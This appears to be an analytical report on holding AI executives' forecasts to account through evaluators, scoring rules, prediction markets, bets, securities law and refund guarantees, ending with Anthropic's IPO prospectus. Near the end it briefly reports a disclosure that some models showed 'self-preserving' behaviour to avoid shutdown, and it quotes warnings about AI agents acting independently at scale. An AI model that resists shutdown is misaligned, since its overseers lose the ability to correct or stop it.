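OpenAI also counts these assessments towards the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The leading AI companies signed this voluntary agreement with President Trump in September. It calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator, but CNBC notes that it doesn't specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. A company can therefore comply with the accord without giving evaluators the same access as an employee.

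### What a fiscal council has and an AI evaluator lacks

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a legal right to information, whereas an AI evaluator has to negotiate for it. The chancellor needs MPs' consent to appoint the OBR's chair, but AI companies choose their evaluators alone, and OpenAI also vets their individual staff members. The OBR has to publish on a schedule, whether the economy is doing well or badly. Nobody has to adopt an AI evaluator's conclusions or explain why they haven't.

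Some proposals would fill these gaps. In October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute in public. Apollo also warns that evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when making decisions. A rule like the OBR's, requiring companies to explain why they reject a finding, would address this with little extra work.

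The right to information probably requires a law. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission's AI Office to demand documents and run its own evaluations of general-purpose models. METR advises that office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

Funding is an easier problem. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue, at its July to September 2026 rate, would raise about $67 million a year, almost as much as METR's recent commitments. If a public body collected the levy and chose the evaluators, Anthropic would pay for its own evaluation but could not reward evaluators for favorable reviews.

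None of this would yet give the public an independent AI forecast. OpenAI's four assessments cover how its models behave and how well it monitors them, not whether Altman's timeline is realistic. An evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic could do for timelines what the OBR does for budgets. Every six months, it could publish a dated forecast of what the company's models will be able to do, and later publish its errors.

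## Can payments, bets or legal liability make forecasters accountable?

AI executives will keep making forecasts even if an independent body publishes better ones. Payments for accuracy, bets and lawsuits could make the executives' forecasts more honest by making errors expensive. These measures will work only if an error costs an executive a lot compared with what the executive gains when people believe the forecast.

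### Why paying for accuracy isn't enough

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of paying a forecaster so that she expects to earn the most by reporting her true belief, if she has nothing else at stake. For example, she might pay a penalty of K(r − x)², where r is the probability she reports, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and K sets the size of the penalty. If she believes the probability is q, she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting q.

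Now suppose she also gains S for each unit of reported probability, so that saying 100% instead of 0% earns her S. Her expected payoff is

Sr − K(r − q)² − Kq(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on what she says. A small exaggeration costs her very little, because the penalty for it is the square of a small number, but it still earns her money. Her best report is therefore

r = q + S/(2K),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

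If S and K are both $1 million, she exaggerates by 50 percentage points, reporting 80% for something she thinks has a 30% chance. K would have to be $10 million to limit the exaggeration to 5 points. Even an honest forecaster who believed 30% would then expect to pay $2.1 million in penalties, so she would want a large fee to take part.

The stakes in AI are much larger than $1 million. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at around $1.5 trillion in its November share offering. If moving a forecast from 0% to 100% raised that value by 0.1%, S would be $1.5 billion for the shareholders as a group, and K would have to be $15 billion.

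### Cancelling the stake

Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* proposes a *compensation rule*, under which the decision maker pays the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The deduction cancels the expert's stake in the decision, so the expert again does best by telling the truth.

In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a $500 kickback if the mayor chooses the hall, which he will do if she puts the chance of rain above 40%. With K = $1,000, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% loses only about $10 in expected score by reporting 41%, so she reports 41% to get the kickback. If the mayor deducts $500 from her pay whenever he chooses the hall, the deduction cancels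 the kickback and she has no reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

This works only if the mayor knows the kickback is $500. If he thinks it is $400, she still gains $100 when he chooses the hall, and she will claim a chance above 40% whenever she believes it is more than about 8%. If K were $10,000, she would do this only when she believed the chance was above 30%. Boutilier shows that the penalties need to be steep only near the 40% threshold, because an exaggeration that doesn't cross it doesn't change the decision.

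A legislator could hardly use a compensation rule on Altman, because they would need to know what every possible decision was worth to OpenAI, and Altman would have a reason to misreport that too. It is simpler to ask experts who sell their shares before they give advice.

### Limited budgets and bribes

Wüthrich, York and Parkes prove in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that no payment scheme with a finite budget can rule out manipulation by experts with their own stakes, unless the decision ignores the experts' beliefs.

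The main example is a city that spends more on flood barriers when experts think a hurricane is more likely. Suppose it spends $100 million multiplied by the average forecast probability. Ten experts each gain a tenth of a cent for every dollar spent, and the city has $1 million to reward accuracy, or up to $100,000 per expert. An expert who raises her forecast from 0% to 100% adds $10 million to the spending, which is worth $10,000 to her. By the formula above, she exaggerates by 10,000/(2 × 100,000) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If all ten do this, the city spends $5 million too much.

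In general, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the effect of manipulation on this kind of decision is

(total stakes / budget) × slope² / number of experts.

The slope is how much the spending changes when the average forecast goes from 0 to 1, here $100 million. Doubling the budget halves the manipulation. Halving the slope cuts the manipulation to a quarter, but the city then also responds less to real danger. Adding experts helps because each has less influence over the decision. However, if every new expert has the same stake, total stakes grow as fast as the number of experts and the manipulation doesn't shrink, so asking ten AI executives instead of one helps little.

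Bribes are easier to deter. Suppose the city's ten experts have no stake of their own, but a construction company that earns 10 cents on every dollar of spending promises them a combined bribe of 1 cent per dollar. The experts believe the chance of a hurricane is 30%, so honest forecasts would lead to $30 million of spending. With a $1 million accuracy budget, the bribe adds $5 million to the spending, so the company earns an extra $500,000 and pays $350,000 in bribes. With a $2 million budget, the bribe adds only $2.5 million, and the company is better off not bribing anyone because it would earn an extra $250,000 but pay $325,000.

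The two cases differ because the company must pay the bribe on all the spending, including the $30 million that would have happened anyway, whereas an expert with her own stake doesn't have to pay anyone. A briber who knew what the experts would honestly have said could offer to pay only for the increase in spending, and would be harder to deter. Most stakes in AI are shares, salaries and careers, which work like the experts' own stakes in the first example.

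### Can someone buy a market's forecast?

A *prediction market* sells contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests roughly a 30% chance. Anyone who pushes the price away from the event's true probability gives other traders a chance to profit by pushing it back. But manipulation can be worth the cost. Suppose a company buys a million contracts on AGI by 2030 at an average of 35 cents, which moves the price from 30 to 40 cents. If the true probability is 30%, the company's expected loss is $50,000, which is a low price for the publicity if newspapers report the 40% figure.

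Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested how long a manipulated price lasts in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025). They made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and tracked the prices. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate.

Traders may correct prices faster when they can win real money, but a large enough buyer can still hold a price up for a while. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that a single trader on the exchange Intrade placed about a third of the money bet there on Mitt Romney in the two weeks before the 2012 US presidential election, and lost almost $4 million. They could not tell whether he was manipulating the price or just wrong.

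Long waits for payouts are a further problem for markets on AGI. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI hasn't arrived, and a trader is 95% sure it will pay. If she can earn 4% a year on bonds, the contract is worth about 64 cents to her today. Betting against it would also tie up her money, so she has no reason to trade at any price between about 64 and 97 cents. Some sites now pay interest on money tied up in bets, which narrows that range.

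AI companies can also influence many of the outcomes that people bet on, such as when a model is released. Wüthrich and colleagues mention research on a similar problem, in which an employee who predicts a late software release has a reason to delay it.

A bet also needs someone to decide who won. In March 2025, the prediction market Polymarket paid out on a bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States that month, though no deal had been signed. Holders of a particular digital token vote on Polymarket's disputed outcomes, and one large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. A vote on whether AGI had arrived would be easier to dispute and could matter to much richer voters.

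### Bets that executives didn't take

In 2022 Marcus and others offered Musk a $500,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, which he never accepted. In 2024 Marcus offered to bet $1 million against Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the entrepreneur Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't accept that bet either, and he would have lost it.

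His silence is weak evidence that he doubted the forecast. He may not have wanted to give a critic publicity, and $10 million is a trivial sum for the richest man in the world. Accepting would not have shown much confidence either, because he could easily afford to lose, and someone with his shareholdings can gain far more than $10 million if people believe in a short timeline.

People with less at stake sometimes bet. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet with Marcus in late 2024 on ten difficult tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. If money were his only consideration, Brundage should have accepted only if he was at least 91% sure of winning, but he may also have valued the attention the bet brought to the question.

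Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they win. The economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem in 2017 by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in that danger, $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. The bet is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 2% above inflation, the bet was worth taking only if he thought the chance of AI ending the world by then was above about 35%. If he would otherwise have had to pay 5.5%, it was worth taking however small he thought that chance was.

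Even a friendly bet needs a neutral judge. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that within three years an AI system would be able to draw several complicated scenes correctly. Three months later he judged the results himself and declared victory too early. He withdrew the claim when readers objected to his judging, and won the bet in 2025.

### What American securities law punishes

Securities law, unlike a bet, applies to executives whether or not they agree to it. But its standards are looser for forecasts than for statements of fact. Courts dismiss claims about puffery, or vague optimism, as a judge did with the first investors' suit over Musk's self-driving promises. This gives executives a reason to be vague. "AGI is in sight" is legally safer for a company than "AI will write 90% of our code by September", although listeners can check only the second against what happened.

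More specific forecasts by listed companies get a *safe harbour* under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which makes investors prove the speaker knew a forecast was false. A company can also win by showing that it identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Several appeals courts treat these as separate defences, so a good enough warning may protect even a forecast the speaker didn't believe. Congress wanted companies to publish forecasts, and many would have stopped if every missed target brought a lawsuit.

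The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings (IPOs). Investors who buy shares in an IPO can also sue the company over a false statement of an important fact in its prospectus without proving intent to deceive. Companies therefore usually leave long-range forecasts out of the prospectus.

Until 2024 some companies avoided this restriction by merging with a *SPAC*, a listed shell company, and claiming the safe harbour for forecasts made during the merger. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2022 on startups with less than $10 million of annual revenue that had listed this way in 2021. Nearly half had missed their 2021 targets or expected to. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, has since removed the safe harbour for these mergers.

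The SEC has also brought cases over "AI washing", or false claims about using AI. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a total of $400,000. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers in the Philippines made by hand. These cases, like the ones Tesla lost, were about what a product could already do, and the SEC doesn't seem to have punished anyone for an AI timeline.

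### Anthropic's prospectus

By the end of 2026, investors could read prospectuses from two leading American AI developers. SpaceX, which had taken over Musk's xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. OpenAI's filing is still confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so outsiders can't yet compare what the company tells investors with what Altman says on podcasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to list until 2027.

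Securities law restricts how companies preparing an IPO can promote it, and this affected what Anthropic said well before it sold any shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced its draft filing in June, it gave no price or number of shares and cited the rule that allows such limited notices. In October it declined to answer questions from the Los Angeles Times, citing the same kind of restriction.

The table compares three of the public warnings with the prospectus. The wording comes from Nolan, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

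| Subject | What Anthropic or Amodei said in public | What the prospectus says |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| AI agents acting on their own | Within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" |
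| AI that improves itself | It could come sooner than people are ready for | AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" |

These passages of the prospectus describe the same dangers but leave out Amodei's probability and his dates. Lawyers prefer to say that something "could" happen because such a claim is almost impossible to prove false, so the omissions don't necessarily mean that Anthropic's leaders believe something different from what they say in public.

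A company that warns that something could happen has less legal protection if it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders could misuse people's data when, they alleged, it knew that one company already had. Rulings like this give AI companies a strong reason to disclose incidents as facts. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that some models have already shown "self-preserving" behaviour to avoid being shut down, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

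The law also makes it safer to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. Investors who buy shares because of false optimism can sue, but people who stay away because of an exaggerated warning generally can't. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that only actual buyers and sellers can sue for securities fraud. The same pressure probably affected Anthropic's forecasts of its business. IBTimes Australia reports that the company claims "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" but tells investors not to expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. Legal pressure doesn't fully explain how much companies warn investors, though, since the same law applied to Anthropic and SpaceX. Boston 25 News counts 93 pages of risks out of 335 in Anthropic's filing and 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

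Investors weren't deterred, and WGCU reports that the shares sold for $83, above the planned range, and ended their first day 17% higher. The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. They also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, so other shareholders can't vote them out over a bad forecast and would have to sue. Now that Anthropic is listed, the safe harbour can protect its future forecasts as well.

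### Keeping score and putting revenue at risk

Outsiders can score forecasts without anyone's permission. Rodney Brooks, whose prediction about driverless taxis proved too pessimistic, has graded his own dated predictions every January since 2018 and plans to continue until 2050. Few company executives do anything similar, so critics tend to keep score for them and choose which forecasts to include. If an executive made 50 forecasts and 40 came true, a website that collected failures would list 10 and an admirer could list 40. A fair scorecard would record every forecast, and what would count as success, when the executive made it. Even then, a poor score would harm only the executive's reputation.

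A company could instead promise to refund part of a customer's price if its forecast is wrong. Suppose it sells a $1 million contract for software that it says will do 90% of a customer's invoicing within 18 months. It makes $400,000 in profit before any refund, and promises to refund $600,000 if the software falls short. A company that is 80% confident in the forecast expects to make $280,000, while one that is only 20% confident expects to lose $80,000 and would rather not offer the refund.

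Unlike the loss from a fixed bet, the refund grows with the number of customers who believe the forecast, because the company may have to repay each of them. But it doesn't protect investors who bought shares because of the same forecast, and a company that sincerely believes an overly optimistic forecast will offer the refund too. It also requires a test of success that both sides accept. OpenAI and Microsoft found such a test hard to write for AGI, but writing one is much easier when success can be measured by counting invoices.

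Some companies charge for results instead of relying on a forecast, so buyers don't need to believe any claim about what AI will be able to do in 18 months. Intercom, which sells customer service software, has charged 99 cents for each customer question its AI agent resolves.
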